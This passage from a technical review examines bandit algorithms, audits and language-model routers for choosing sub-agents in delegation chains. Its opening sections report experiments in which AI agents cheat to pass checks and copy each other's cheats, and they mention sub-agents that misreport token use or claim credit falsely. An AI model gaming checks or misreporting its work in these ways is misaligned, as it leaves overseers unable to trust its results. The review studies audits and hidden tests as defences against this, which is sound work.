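Vaid's agents weren't competing for tasks. If a bandit algorithm were choosing among them, it would favor the cheaters, adding to the effect of copying. On these problems a cheater always passes and an honest agent never does, so the gap in success rates is 1, and UCB1 would give the honest agent at most 60 of the first 1,000 tasks. Because agents copy each other, choosing one arm also changes another, so success rates are no longer stationary. Once every agent cheats, they all pass, and the check no longer gives any basis for choosing between them.

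### What audits can restore

A delegator can go back to measuring real success by thoroughly inspecting a random share ε of the tasks and updating its bandit algorithm only on those. If the inspections are reliable and no sub-agent can predict them, each arm's inspected results average out at its true success rate. The effect is the same as losing a share 1 − ε of the results at random, so the UCB1 bound becomes

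(1/ε) · (UCB1 bound for εn tasks).

With a 5% inspection rate and 10,000 tasks, the bound on b's loss from choosing between d and e is about 2,030 successes, compared with a loss of 5,000 from always using d. The bound is large, but it again grows logarithmically with the number of tasks. With a gap of 0.1 and the same inspection rate, the bound would be far above the loss from always using the worse agent.

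Zhou and colleagues use random audits to get agents to report their confidence honestly. Their mechanism cancels the benefit of being selected, charges each agent for the value lost when it displaces others, and scores its stated confidence against the audited outcome. Dividing the audited payments by the audit probability keeps their average correct, but makes each one 20 times as large at a 5% audit rate. They prove that an agent's only best report is then its true confidence. In a test where agents could look up the expected payoff of each possible report, 0.8% crossed the selection threshold by misreporting, compared with 75.3% under the accuracy penalty alone. Under a simpler mechanism without the displacement charge, 2.1% did.

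The proof assumes that the delegator knows exactly how much each agent values being selected, and that agents care only about the current round. It also assumes that the work is finished before the agent states its confidence, so the payments give the agent no incentive to do the task well. A language-model agent may not value the payments at all unless its instructions or training make it do so.

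Written contracts use fewer resources than audits but are weaker. Prakash proposes attaching an objective, a budget, a deadline and a maximum delegation depth to each task, and having the delegator check the budget and deadline when the result comes back. But a sub-agent can misreport the tokens it used, nothing enforces the depth limit while the task runs, and the success criteria are free text that no program can verify.

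The timing of an audit matters if other agents can see the work. In Vaid's experiments, after a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests. No one has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would stop the remaining copying.

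## Algorithms designed for onward delegation

Payments and audits deal with sub-agents that want something other than success. Bandit algorithms designed specifically for onward delegation mostly assume honest agents and focus on the difficulty that every agent in the network is learning at the same time. The evidence for these algorithms comes almost entirely from simulations of a few thousand tasks, a range in which most of the regret theorems are uninformative.

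### Each agent judges its neighbours

In *Algorithms for Recursive Delegation*, Afanador, Baptista and Oren (2019) study pass-through chains in which any agent may execute the task or pass it on. To make this a single choice, they give each agent a dummy agent that can only execute, like the virtual copies in Oren's later model. In the running example, b would have three arms: d, e and its own dummy.

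After a dummy executes the task, every agent in the chain learns whether the task succeeded. If a picked b, b picked e and e succeeded, a records a success for b, b for e, and e for its dummy. Each agent therefore gives its choice full credit for the end-of-chain result, as in one of the two best-performing blame-sharing rules in Burnett and Oren's work.

Any bandit rule can run on these records. Afanador and colleagues tested UCB1, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, which picks the arm with the best average except on a small random share ε of tasks. They compared these with two algorithms of their own, DID and DIG.

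DID, short for Dynamically Indexed Delegation, uses the Gittins index. This index solves a version of the bandit problem in which later results count for less, so that a success t tasks from now is worth βᵗ, with β between 0 and 1. The index of an arm is the highest value of

(expected discounted successes) / (expected discounted number of tasks)

that a delegator could get from that arm alone by choosing well when to stop using it.

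Suppose β = 0.9 and the delegator knows nothing about an arm, so its expected success rate is 0.5. The delegator could try it once, drop it after a failure and keep it for good after a success. One success raises the expected rate to 2/3, and the tasks after the first have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The ratio is then (0.5 + 0.5 × 9 × 2/3) / (1 + 0.5 × 9) = 3.5/5.5, or 0.64. The index is at least that high, because a better stopping rule may exist, and its excess over 0.5 is the value of being able to learn about the arm.

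If the arms are independent and the delegator knows the probabilities that govern them, always picking the highest index is optimal. An arm may even change when it is used, as b does when it learns, provided the delegator can follow the changes. DID does not make use of this. It computes an approximate index from a neighbour's successes and failures, as if the neighbour's success rate were fixed:

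index ≈ μ + √(μ(1−μ)/(n+1)) · ψ(1/((n+1) ln(1/β))).

Here μ is the neighbour's average, n is its number of results, and ψ is a piecewise function. A neighbour's index doesn't change while other neighbours get tasks, so DID may never retry one that has fallen behind, even if it has since improved. The printed formula for ψ also seems to contain an error. It gives negative values for arguments between 0.2 and 5, although the paper describes ψ as non-negative. With β = 0.9, this would turn the bonus into a penalty for any neighbour with 1 to 46 results.

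DIG, the delegation game, adapts the quitting game from game theory, in which players repeatedly choose whether to continue or quit, and everyone gets a reward as soon as one player quits. In DIG, continuing means delegating and quitting means executing the task. A delegator turns its reward estimates into a probability of delegating to each neighbour and considers the neighbour with the highest estimated reward. It delegates to that neighbour if the corresponding probability exceeds a random threshold, and otherwise executes the task itself. A neighbour that receives the task compares two estimated rewards to decide whether to execute it or repeat the procedure as a delegator. DIG gives no bonus to neighbours that have had few tasks, but it adds a neighbour's option to delegate further as a factor in the decision.

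### What the 2019 simulations found

Each simulation had 156 agents and ran for 1,000 trials from 100 different starting states. In the tree, the first delegator has five sub-agents, each of these has five of its own, and each of those has another five. In the random networks, agents pick neighbours from random samples of five. The regular lattice is a grid, and the periodic lattice is the same but with opposite edges joined. In the scale-free network, a few agents have far more links than the rest. The table gives the probability of success at the end.

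| Network | DIG | DID | UCB1 | Thompson sampling | ε-greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree | 0.975 | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.947 | 0.927 |
| Random | 0.985 | 0.974 | 0.858 | 0.906 | 0.931 |
| Regular lattice | 0.969 | 0.927 | 0.933 | 0.886 | 0.866 |
| Periodic lattice | 0.959 | 0.937 | 0.943 | 0.811 | 0.863 |
| Scale-free | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.966 | 0.831 | 0.818 |

DIG performed best on four of the five network types. On scale-free networks, UCB1 had a higher probability of success and a lower average regret (0.228, against 0.340 for DIG), which contradicts the abstract's claim that the simulations are "consistently demonstrating its superiority".

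DIG's largest lead over UCB1 is on random networks, but the algorithms did not face the same networks there, because each algorithm's delegation probabilities also determine which links form. DIG may have started with an advantage on every type of network, because its input includes rewards sampled from the random variables that describe the agents' abilities, while DID starts with its counters at zero.

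It is also unclear how far these figures measure real successes. The paper calculates regret from the likelihood of success given by the first delegator's own strategy or bandit index. If the figures in the table are such estimates, a rule that overestimates its chance of success would score too well. With 156 agents, 1,000 tasks is only about six per agent, so success rates around 95% look surprisingly high for rules that start with no information about the agents.

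*Delegating via Quitting Games* (Afanador, Oren and Baptista, 2018), an earlier version of the work, suggests how much the scores depend on the set-up. Agents again had five neighbours each and up to four levels of delegation. On trees, DIG scored 0.931, DID 0.910, ε-greedy 0.898 and UCB1 0.896. DIG's score rose by 0.044 between the 2018 version and the later one, which is more than its lead over UCB1 in either version (0.035 in 2018 and 0.027 later). In the 2018 version, the bandit rules also ran on networks modelled on the state that DIG had settled into.

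The paper from 2019 includes two lemmas, but they limit sampling effort, not regret. For DIG, the proof calls for

(2/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

samples to keep the chance of an estimate being off by more than the tolerance ε below δ/n, where n is the number of agents. With 156 agents, a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 5%, this is about 1,750 samples, more than the simulations had trials. The proof also relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent samples, although the agents adapt to each other's results. The lemma for DID gives a similar bound, and Afanador and colleagues conclude that DIG needs less sampling. But they compare two upper limits, and the algorithm with the lower limit may still need more samples in practice.

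They also report that in the tree, no algorithm's regret exceeded UCB1's theoretical limit. This is weak evidence that the guarantee holds under delegation, since at 1,000 tasks the limit is usually far above any plausible regret. The simulations are reasonable evidence that DIG beats simple bandit rules in some networks of learning agents, but they don't provide a replacement for the logarithmic guarantee.

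### Tracing the value of a sub-agent to the agents below it

In Oren's approach, a delegator judges a sub-agent by the agents it could pass the task to, instead of by its past results. Four bandit rules each have a delegation-aware version that calculates a route's value by working backward from its end. The delegator ignores routes that return to an agent already in the chain.

For ε-greedy, the value of b is what b would achieve by following the same rule:

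value of b = (1 − ε) · (highest value among its sub-agents) + ε · (average value of its sub-agents).

If the estimates are 0.9 for e and 0.4 for d, and ε is 0.1, the value of b is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.875. Agent a then prefers b to c, which is valued at 0.7, even if b's own record is still poor.

The pseudocode for this calculation (Algorithm 1) seems to contain an error. It should add up the sub-agents' values for the average, but each step overwrites the previous one, so only the last sub-agent's value is included. Agent b's value is then 0.855 or 0.83, depending on the order, while c's stays at 0.7 because c has only one sub-agent. The error therefore puts agents with more sub-agents at a disadvantage. It may appear only in the printed version, and it has little effect when ε is small.

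The delegation-aware UCB rule computes an index for each executing agent and passes the highest one upward, as Flat UCB does, but multiplies the exploration bonus by a constant C. Beta-UCB instead uses the standard deviation of the Beta belief as the bonus. The choice of bonus greatly affects how much an algorithm explores. After 40 tasks in total, an agent with nine successes in ten tasks has a UCB1 bonus of 0.86, while the standard deviation of the belief about it is about 0.10.

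In the delegation-aware version of Thompson sampling, the delegator draws a success rate for each executing agent and follows the route to the highest draw. In the Flat UCB example, d succeeded in 4 of 10 tasks, e in 9 of 10 and f in 14 of 20. Ordinary Thompson sampling at a draws rates for b, with 13 successes in 20 tasks, and c, with 14 in 20, and picks b about 37% of the time. The delegation-aware version draws rates for d, e and f, and picks b about 86% of the time.

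If several routes lead to the same executing agent, Oren draws only once for that agent and uses the result on every route. This is meant to save computing time, but it also avoids a bias towards agents reachable by many routes. With separate draws, an untried agent reachable by two routes would be judged by the higher draw, which averages 2/3, while a single draw averages 1/2.

If every agent in the chain uses the same draws, the task reaches the executing agent that ordinary Thompson sampling would pick from the full list. As with Flat UCB, the arms are then stationary, so the logarithmic guarantee applies.

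### When delegation-aware rules help

Oren compared each rule with its standard version on random networks of 20 agents, in which any two agents had a 30% chance of a link, and averaged the regret over 100 networks. Thompson sampling improved, ε-greedy hardly changed, and UCB1 got worse. Beta-UCB did worse than its standard version at first, because it explored more, but overtook it later.

Much of the result for UCB1 is explained by setting the constant C to 3. The number of tasks that UCB1 gives to a worse agent grows with C², so it explores nine times as much as usual. Over 20,000 tasks, each agent that is worse by 0.3 would get roughly 2,000, and with 19 such agents the tasks would run out before UCB1 had finished comparing them. The standard version explores less because each delegator has only a handful of neighbours to compare.

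Reducing the constant C to 1 lowered the regret of both UCB1 versions, though the standard one remained better. The same change made the delegation-aware Beta-UCB much worse, since its bonus was already small. A delegator would therefore have to tune C separately for each rule.

Other networks gave these results:

| Change | Thompson sampling | UCB rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 agents instead of 20 | Delegation-aware version better | Beta-UCB improves |
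| 50 agents | Delegation-aware version better | Standard Beta-UCB still ahead after 20,000 tasks, but by less and less |
| Chance of a link doubled to 60% | Continues to perform well | Struggle with the additional exploration |
| Scale-free network | Almost no difference between versions | Almost no difference between versions |

In the scale-free network, agents had few choices, so there was little to gain from considering the whole route. Adding agents or links increases the number of possible routes, but Thompson sampling only has to learn about the executing agents, not try every route.

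All of this assumes that every agent sees the whole network and knows the record of every executing agent. Oren acknowledges that real delegators may have only partial information. A sub-agent might claim credit for a success without naming the agent that achieved it, or blame a failure on the agent it had chosen. In a simple tree, b could instead report only its highest draw to a, which requires the same honesty as Flat UCB.

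### Why the papers rank Thompson sampling differently

In the simulations of Afanador and colleagues, Thompson sampling came fourth or last of the five algorithms on every type of network. In Oren's results, it gained most reliably. The results differ mainly because the arms were different. In the simulations of Afanador and colleagues, each agent rated its neighbours by their past results while those neighbours were still learning. Thompson sampling soon stops trying an arm with a poor record, so it can abandon a good delegator that started badly. In Oren's version, the arms are the executing agents, whose success rates don't change.

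The implementations may differ too. Afanador and colleagues say they obtained Thompson sampling from a Bayesian variant of ε-greedy "with no exploration". If that rule picked the highest average rather than the highest random draw, it wasn't Thompson sampling in the usual sense and could easily get stuck on a poor neighbour. Their simulations also stopped after 1,000 tasks, while some of Oren's ran for 20,000.

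Oren did not include DIG in the comparison, so neither paper shows which algorithm is better. When the delegator can see the executing agents' records, delegation-aware Thompson sampling has the stronger case because it restores the conditions of a known theorem. Without those records, DIG has the better simulation results, though there are doubts about how they were measured.

### Experts who try the task first

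In a referral network, an expert tries to solve a problem and passes it on only after failing. Unlike a serial chain, a referral chain succeeds if any member does. *Distributed Learning in Referral Networks* (KhudaBukhsh, 2017) gives the example of a physician who may treat a patient or refer the patient to a colleague. *Learning and the Efficiency of Expert Referrals* uses data on 4.5 million joint replacements and finds that primary care physicians adjust their referrals according to how their own patients fared.

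An expert's colleagues can matter more than the expert's own skill. Suppose one expert solves 40% of problems and has a colleague who solves 90% of the rest. Together they solve 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 94%. Another expert solves 50%, but their best colleague solves only 20% of the rest, so together they solve 60%.

In these simulations, experts report success back along the chain one link at a time. If A refers a problem to B, B refers it to C, and C solves it, C tells B and B tells A. A records a success for B and never learns about C. Each expert keeps separate records for each topic.

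KhudaBukhsh found that the best rule for a single referral was DIEL, short for Distributed Interval Estimation Learning. It picks the colleague with the highest value of

m + s/√n,

where m is the average result, s is the standard deviation of the results and n is their number. Every colleague starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. KhudaBukhsh ran the rules on 1,000 simulated networks, each with 100 experts and ten topics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one referral allowed:

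| Rule | After 500 problems per expert | After 2,000 | After 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random referral | 54.5 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| UCB1 | 57.8 | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 63.0 | 71.1 | 75.5 |
| Always the best average so far | 70.6 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| DIEL | 67.7 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| Perfect knowledge of skills | 79.5 | 79.4 | 79.5 |

UCB1 starts slowly because its exploration bonus stays large for thousands of problems. An expert has about 16 colleagues, so 5,000 problems spread over ten topics give at most 31 referrals per colleague and topic. The bonus is then still around 0.63, more than most differences in skill. Early on, even the rule that never deliberately explores does far better. In a random subset of 200 networks, run for 20,000 problems per expert, the other leading rules still hadn't caught up with DIEL.

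However, DIEL has no guarantee to match this performance. After k failures and no real successes, a colleague's index is 2/(k + 2), which is 0.67 after one failure. A colleague who would solve 90% of problems fails the first one 10% of the time. If a rival who solves 70% then keeps an index above 0.67, the better colleague never gets another referral, and the expert loses 200 successes per 1,000 referrals. UCB1 avoids this because a colleague's bonus grows while they receive no referrals, which doesn't happen in DIEL.

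Tests with real programs gave a similar ranking. In *Robust Learning in Expert Networks*, KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2017) used 100 programs that search for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula. Each program was tuned to one of six types of formula, and faster solutions earned higher rewards. DIEL again did best, and UCB1 improved most slowly.

### Longer referral chains and changing skills

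Allowing more referrals raises the success rate of every rule. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues found that DIEL with two referrals solved more problems than UCB1 with three. But KhudaBukhsh found that with three referrals, Optimistic Thompson Sampling slightly overtook DIEL towards the end. In this version of Thompson sampling, a draw is never below the colleague's average. Optimistic Thompson Sampling kept exploring after DIEL had largely stopped, so it discovered experts who were weak themselves but had since found strong colleagues.

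Agent b in the running example faces this problem. With occasional random referrals added, DIEL slightly outperformed Optimistic Thompson Sampling in the long run but lost part of its early advantage.

The problem is milder here than it might be in a delegation chain, because each expert also receives problems directly from users. An expert who gets no referrals from colleagues still learns whom to refer problems to. In the running example, b learns only from the tasks a sends it, so b cannot improve if a sends it none. Judging a sub-agent by its results should therefore be safer when it has many clients than when it depends on a single delegator.

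In *Expertise Drift in Referral Networks*, KhudaBukhsh and Carbonell (2018) let experts' skills change at random, up to 40 times per topic. DIEL was ahead at first, but Thompson sampling and Optimistic Thompson Sampling overtook it with more data. Hybrid performed best. It starts with Optimistic Thompson Sampling and, when the success rate over the latest 100 referrals stops improving, switches to a cautious rule that caps each draw at the colleague's average and then adds DIEL's bonus.

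Caution can help when an expert's skill declines. In a simple test, one expert solves all of the first ten tasks and 66% of later ones, while another solves 75% throughout. Over 1,000 runs, DIEL settled on the better expert 68.3% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the cautious rule, which takes the lower of the average and a random draw. An average that includes old successes overstates the declining expert's current skill, and taking the lower value partly corrects for this.

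Hybrid performed nearly as well as a rule that was always given the current skills. But in this simulation, an expert's skills changed whether or not anyone used that expert, and each problem allowed only one referral. The result therefore shows that Hybrid can track outside changes, such as an update to a sub-agent's language model, but not that it would give a neglected delegator enough tasks to learn. KhudaBukhsh and Carbonell also point out that DIEL and their cautious rule have no known finite-time regret bounds.

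Changes in network membership caused less trouble. When KhudaBukhsh and colleagues replaced 5% of the experts at regular intervals, DIEL reached 76.9%, compared with 78.0% in a fixed network. Workload limits also did little harm. The rule that always picks the expert with the best average even improved slightly when no expert could take more than twice a fair share of the problems, because the limit forced it to try other experts.

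### Supply chains with a budget

A delegator often has to pay for each task, including the ones it uses for learning. *Adaptive Budgeted Bandit Algorithms for Trust Development in a Supply-Chain* (Sen, Ridgway and Ripley, 2015) studies a tree of contractors in which each one chooses among its own sub-contractors with a fixed budget. A contractor's total time is its own working time plus the time its sub-contractor takes, so delays add up along the serial chain. The contractor above sees this total and treats a shorter time as a higher reward.

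With a budget, the delegator ranks arms by reward per unit of cost. A sub-agent that succeeds 70% of the time and costs 2 per task is a better choice than one that succeeds 90% of the time and costs 3. A budget of 60 covers 30 tasks with the first, for an expected 21 successes, but only 20 tasks with the second, for an expected 18.

Sen and colleagues introduce three ways to narrow the choice of arms. One, l-split, keeps only the best 1/l of the arms after each round. With eight arms and l = 2, it tries eight, then four, then two, and settles on one after 14 tasks. Another spreads this elimination over a set exploration budget. The last keeps only the arms whose reward per unit of cost exceeds the average by a chosen margin. An eliminated arm can return if the remaining ones deteriorate. The greedy rule, which tries each arm once and then picks whichever has the best reward-to-cost ratio,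 also performed very well on average.

Such rapid elimination saves money when sub-contractors are stationary, but it is risky when they are also learning. A contractor that tries its worst supplier on the first task may lose its client before it can try another. Its record then stops changing, so it can return only if its rivals get worse. In the 2018 version of their work, Afanador and colleagues make the related criticism that agents in this model pursue independent objectives, as if each were discarding options rather than handing over a task.

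Delegators could avoid some of this waste by sharing what they know. Baqueta et al. propose a trust model for delegation chains that combines an agent's past performance with its reputation and references from others. They report that when agents' behaviour changes over time, the model works particularly well compared with models that ignore sub-delegation. If five delegators with similar tasks pooled their records, each would have up to five times as many results to learn from. Each could also give a new sub-agent fewer trial tasks, provided the references are honest.

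## How language-model agents choose whom to rely on

The algorithms described so far keep a numerical record of each agent and choose by applying a fixed rule to it. In many current systems, a language model chooses instead. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models explore enough when they make this choice.

### Two peers and 50 tasks

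The simplest test is a two-armed bandit. A language model passes each arithmetic question either to peer A, which answers 60% correctly, or to peer B, which answers 50% correctly. The prompt for each choice lists both peers' past attempts and successes and includes a reminder that a peer with few attempts may deserve another try. Each model did 30 runs of 50 questions.

Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to give nearly every question to one peer, often the worse one. The bandit algorithm UCB1 usually favoured peer A but kept trying peer B. The pattern was similar across success rates for A from 10% to 90%. Qwen2.5-7B often stayed with A even at 10%. GPT-5 explored the most of the three models, but it still often settled on one peer after a few questions.

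Committing early loses few successes in the 60/50 test. If half the runs stick with A and half with B, the average loss is 2.5 successes in 50 tasks, the same as choosing by coin toss. UCB1 loses about 1.9 by the estimate used earlier. Even if the 50 tasks were split equally between the peers, the worse one would come out ahead about one time in five. Exploration matters more when the peers differ more. With A at 90%, UCB1 loses about three successes, a coin toss loses ten, and a run stuck with B loses 20.

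### Leaving the formula to a calculator

Choi and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-7B varying amounts of help, with two peers whose success rates were 60% and 40%. The table's second column gives the share of runs in which the worse peer received most of the last ten questions.

| Who chooses | Runs stuck with the worse peer | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model alone | 50% | 20.0 |
| The model, with the UCB formula in its prompt | 23% | 13.5 |
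| The model, with UCB scores from a calculator | 0% | 9.9 |
| UCB1 without the model | 0% | 9.8 |

(A regret of 20 means that 100 questions went to the worse peer, so these runs must have been longer than 50 questions.)

Qwen2.5-7B could follow a score but couldn't reliably calculate it. It is a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably handle the formula better. The calculator result is more useful because it means a delegator doesn't need to be good at exploring if an ordinary program computes the indexes for it.

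*DORA Explorer* (2026) uses a stricter measure of being stuck, the share of runs in which the model never picks the best arm in the second half.

### MACE: learning whom to consult

In the main experiments, several agents answer the same question. In each later round, every agent picks a peer, reads that peer's latest answer and revises its own. Each agent keeps the task, so it is consulting a peer rather than delegating, but it still has to learn whom to rely on.

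The proposed method, MACE (Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration), picks the peer with LinUCB, a version of UCB for arms described by features. It uses nine numbers for each pair of agent and peer:

- three measure how much the wording of the peer's answer differs from the agent's own
- three measure how much it differs from the answers of the whole group
- one is the peer's average past reward
- one is the round of discussion
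- one is the constant 1.

Write x for this list of numbers. For each peer, LinUCB keeps a matrix M = λI + Σ xxᵀ and a vector v = Σ r·x, summed over the agent's past consultations of that peer, where r is the reward. The estimated weights are θ = M⁻¹v, and the agent consults the peer with the highest value of

θᵀx + α√(xᵀM⁻¹x).

If the constant were the only feature and λ were 1, a peer with n past consultations would have the index

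(sum of its rewards)/(n+1) + α/√(n+1),

which resembles UCB1 without the logarithm. With all nine features, the bonus depends on how familiar the situation is. A peer that the agent has consulted 50 times in the first round but never in the third still gets a large bonus in the third.

The reward is the average of the new answer's score and its improvement over the old one. On a question with one right answer, going from wrong to right earns 1, staying right earns 0.5, staying wrong earns 0, and going from right to wrong earns −0.5. Computing this reward requires checking the answer after every round against the correct one, which a delegator with real tasks rarely has.

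The next table gives the average accuracy of all agents on held-out test questions after MACE had stopped learning. Each HotpotQA question requires two passages of text. The agents are ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each holding one of ten passages. Math500 contains mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. For both, the agents are GPT-5 and three small models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

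| Who picks the peer | HotpotQA | Math500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACE | 26.9% | 68.3% | 57.6% |
| The language model itself | 24.3% | 60.3% | 46.0% |
| Nobody (always the same neighbour) | 24.7% | 54.2% | 45.2% |
| Chance | 23.8% | 57.6% | 43.9% |

The language models saw the same features as MACE when they chose for themselves, and describing those features in words instead of numbers made almost no difference. Removing the exploration bonus lowered MACE's accuracy on HotpotQA to 19.3%, below random choice. The best values of α were between 0.5 and 1. The weights learned on HotpotQA also worked on another set of questions, 2WikiMultihopQA, where MACE reached 18.2%, compared with 16.2% for random choice and 12.3% for the model's own choices.

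MACE mainly helped weaker agents find a strong one, and these weaker agents account for most of its gains on Math500 and GPQA. Choi and colleagues write that GPT-5 benefits as well, but the figures give little support for this. During the learning phase on GPQA, GPT-5 finished at 67% with MACE, 66% when it chose for itself and 71% with random peers. On the held-back Math500 questions, the corresponding figures were 88%, 87% and 89%.

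### Why GPT-5 kept asking the same peer

On GPQA, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 rounds. Qwen was a reasonable first choice, since before any discussion it answered 35% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for Llama and 10% for Mistral. Choi and colleagues, however, describe GPT-5 as settling on an arbitrary early favourite.

The order changed after one round of discussion, when Mistral was right 46% of the time and Qwen only 24%. After two rounds, the figures were 48% and 34%. Mistral was therefore the better peer to consult in the second and third rounds of each question, but GPT-5 hardly ever did so. Sub-agents that are still learning pose a similar problem on a larger scale, but here the same change recurs with every question. An agent could therefore learn to expect it, and MACE includes the round number as a feature for this purpose.

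GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may choose differently. The closest evidence is a test with a stronger group (GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano), where the models' own choices led to about the same regret as MACE. Final accuracy on the held-back questions was still higher with MACE, at 76.5% versus 72.2%, or about four more correct answers per agent out of 99. The similar regret could mean that these models explore better, or that it matters less whom they ask when all the peers are good, as Choi and colleagues suspect. GPT-4 also started out well ahead of GPT-5, although it is much older, so the set-up may not have brought out GPT-5's full ability.

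Consulting a peer now may also make later rounds more useful. A variant called MACE-TD accounts for this by adding 0.9 times the best estimated value of the next round to the current reward. It did not consistently beat MACE, and its regret on GPQA was noticeably higher.

### The regret theorems for MACE and for greedy choice

For N agents, d features and T rounds, the expected regret of MACE satisfies

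regret(T) ≤ 2α · √(2TNd · ln(1 + T/(dλ))) + 3/2,

if α grows with T in a prescribed way, roughly like √(ln T). The bound is then of order √T · ln T, so the loss per round tends to zero. The proof assumes that the expected reward is an exact linear function of the features and that the weights never change. A peer may improve, but the features must capture the improvement completely. Counts of differing words are unlikely to do that.

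For four agents and nine features, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 90,000 rounds, even if the weights are small, but the GPQA experiment had 297 rounds per phase. The theorem would also require an α of about 6 at that length, several times the values that worked best in practice.

A second theorem concerns greedy choice, the rule that abandoned Q after one failure in the first example. Suppose the best peer succeeds 75% of the time and the others 25%. With two peers, the best one fails its first task while the other succeeds in one run out of 16. Greedy choice then never returns to the best peer, so every later task has a 25% chance of success instead of 75%. With four peers, the best one is abandoned this way in about one run out of seven. The expected loss is then at least 72 successes per 1,000 tasks, and it grows in proportion to T. The theorem doesn't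 apply directly to language models, because they don't always choose the peer with the highest average.

### Names and descriptions

Language models also react to the options' names. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. They named the options with random codes, with the correct labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", or with the same labels but "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table gives regret as a share of the maximum for runs in which the rewards had no random variation.

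| Who chooses | Random codes | Correct names | Swapped names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 (ignores names) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the options were named with random codes, two of the three models did about as well as UCB1, so language models don't always explore too little. When the names were swapped, trying each option once would have revealed the swap, but Qwen and OLMo mostly stuck with the option called "Highest". These names misled Gemini less, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing-recommendation task where product descriptions suggested the wrong choice.

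Models also explored much more when the average rewards were negative (−25, −50 and −75) than when they were positive, although the differences between the options were the same.

A system that chooses sub-agents by their descriptions runs the same risk. A description such as "expert security reviewer" reduces the need for exploration if it is accurate, but the system may keep assigning tasks to that agent after poor results. Replacing the descriptions with random codes and showing the model each agent's record might reduce this bias, but would also remove any accurate information in the descriptions.

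### Routers that learn from results

In another approach, a bandit algorithm assigns the tasks and language models carry them out. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) uses a bandit to pick the most suitable model for a query as work on it progresses. In *Symphony-Coord*, Guan, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a router that assigns subtasks to different agents. It first shortlists agents by their past success, their recent reliability and how well their descriptions match the subtask. The bandit algorithm LinUCB then picks one from the shortlist, using features such as current workload and speed.

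Guan and colleagues tested parts of the system separately on medical questions. The versions with LinUCB learned from 300 questions, and every version then answered 100 new ones:

| Version | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Single agent | 51% |
| Random agent | 52% |
| LinUCB only | 73% |
| Shortlist only, always taking the top agent | 74% |
| Shortlist and LinUCB | 79% |
| Shortlist, LinUCB and splitting into subtasks | 86% |

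With 100 questions, each figure has a standard error of four or five points, so small differences are weak evidence. But the shortlist alone did about as well as learning from 300 questions, and combining the two may work better than using either alone.

Part of the reward arrives only after several attempts at the same task have produced answers and the system has taken a vote. Each step then earns a bonus if its result agrees with the winning answer, which gives steps in the middle of a task some credit based on how it ends. However, agents that share a mistake can outvote one that is right, and the router then learns to prefer them. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this danger and cap the bonus. Their regret theorem covers only immediate rewards, and they leave delayed rewards to future work.

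### Benchmark scores as a head start

A delegator with 50 or 300 tasks can gain a lot from earlier results on similar tasks. With Thompson sampling, it can enter a benchmark score as imaginary successes and failures. The right number to enter is hard to choose because the benchmark may not resemble the delegator's own tasks.

Suppose the benchmark suggests a 90% success rate for one agent, which in fact succeeds at half of the delegator's tasks, while a rival succeeds at 70%. If the benchmark counts as w results, the agent's average falls to 70% only after about w real tasks, because

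(0.9w + 0.5w)/(2w) = 0.7.

Each of those tasks yields 0.2 fewer successes than it would with the rival, so the total loss is about 20 successes if the benchmark counts as 100 results and about two if it counts as ten.

A score that is too low can do more damage. For example, an agent might succeed on 90% of tasks but have a benchmark score of 50%, while a rival is known to succeed on 70%. If the delegator starts with the belief Beta(5, 5) about the better agent, Thompson sampling tries that agent on about one task in ten, and the low estimate is soon corrected. With Beta(50, 50), which gives the score ten times as much weight, it tries that agent on about one task in 60,000. Giving benchmark results little weight is therefore safer.

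### When the models change

New model versions leave even less time to learn. Guan and colleagues prove that if the agents change M times and the router starts learning afresh each time, its regret is of order d · √((M+1)T), up to logarithmic factors. Four changes therefore multiply the regret by about √5, or 2.2.

The rough estimates for UCB1 agree with this. With two agents, a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 tasks, UCB1 loses about 88 successes if nothing changes. If four updates split the tasks into five stretches of 2,000, it loses about 196, or 39 per stretch. Each stretch is far shorter than the 7,100 tasks needed for the UCB1 bound to be useful.

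The theorem assumes that the router knows when a change occurs, but it may not know this when another company runs the sub-agent and updates it without notice. Starting over also discards evidence that may still be partly valid. A delegator could instead keep the old record as a benchmark score with a low weight.

### When failures are expensive

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose a "Delegation Bandit" for deciding whether to delegate at all. In each round, a principal either makes a decision itself or leaves it to an agent, and immediately receives the payoff. In preliminary simulations, UCB converged to the better option in various set-ups. Herrmann and colleagues call this unsurprising because the simulated agents follow fixed rules and each option has a fixed expected payoff.

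They also warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Suppose two agents cause a serious accident in 1% and 2% of their tasks. A delegator would need about 1,200 tasks from each to tell them apart by two standard errors, and those tasks would produce about 35 accidents. Practising on harmless tasks avoids the accidents but works only if the agents behave the same way when the task is important.

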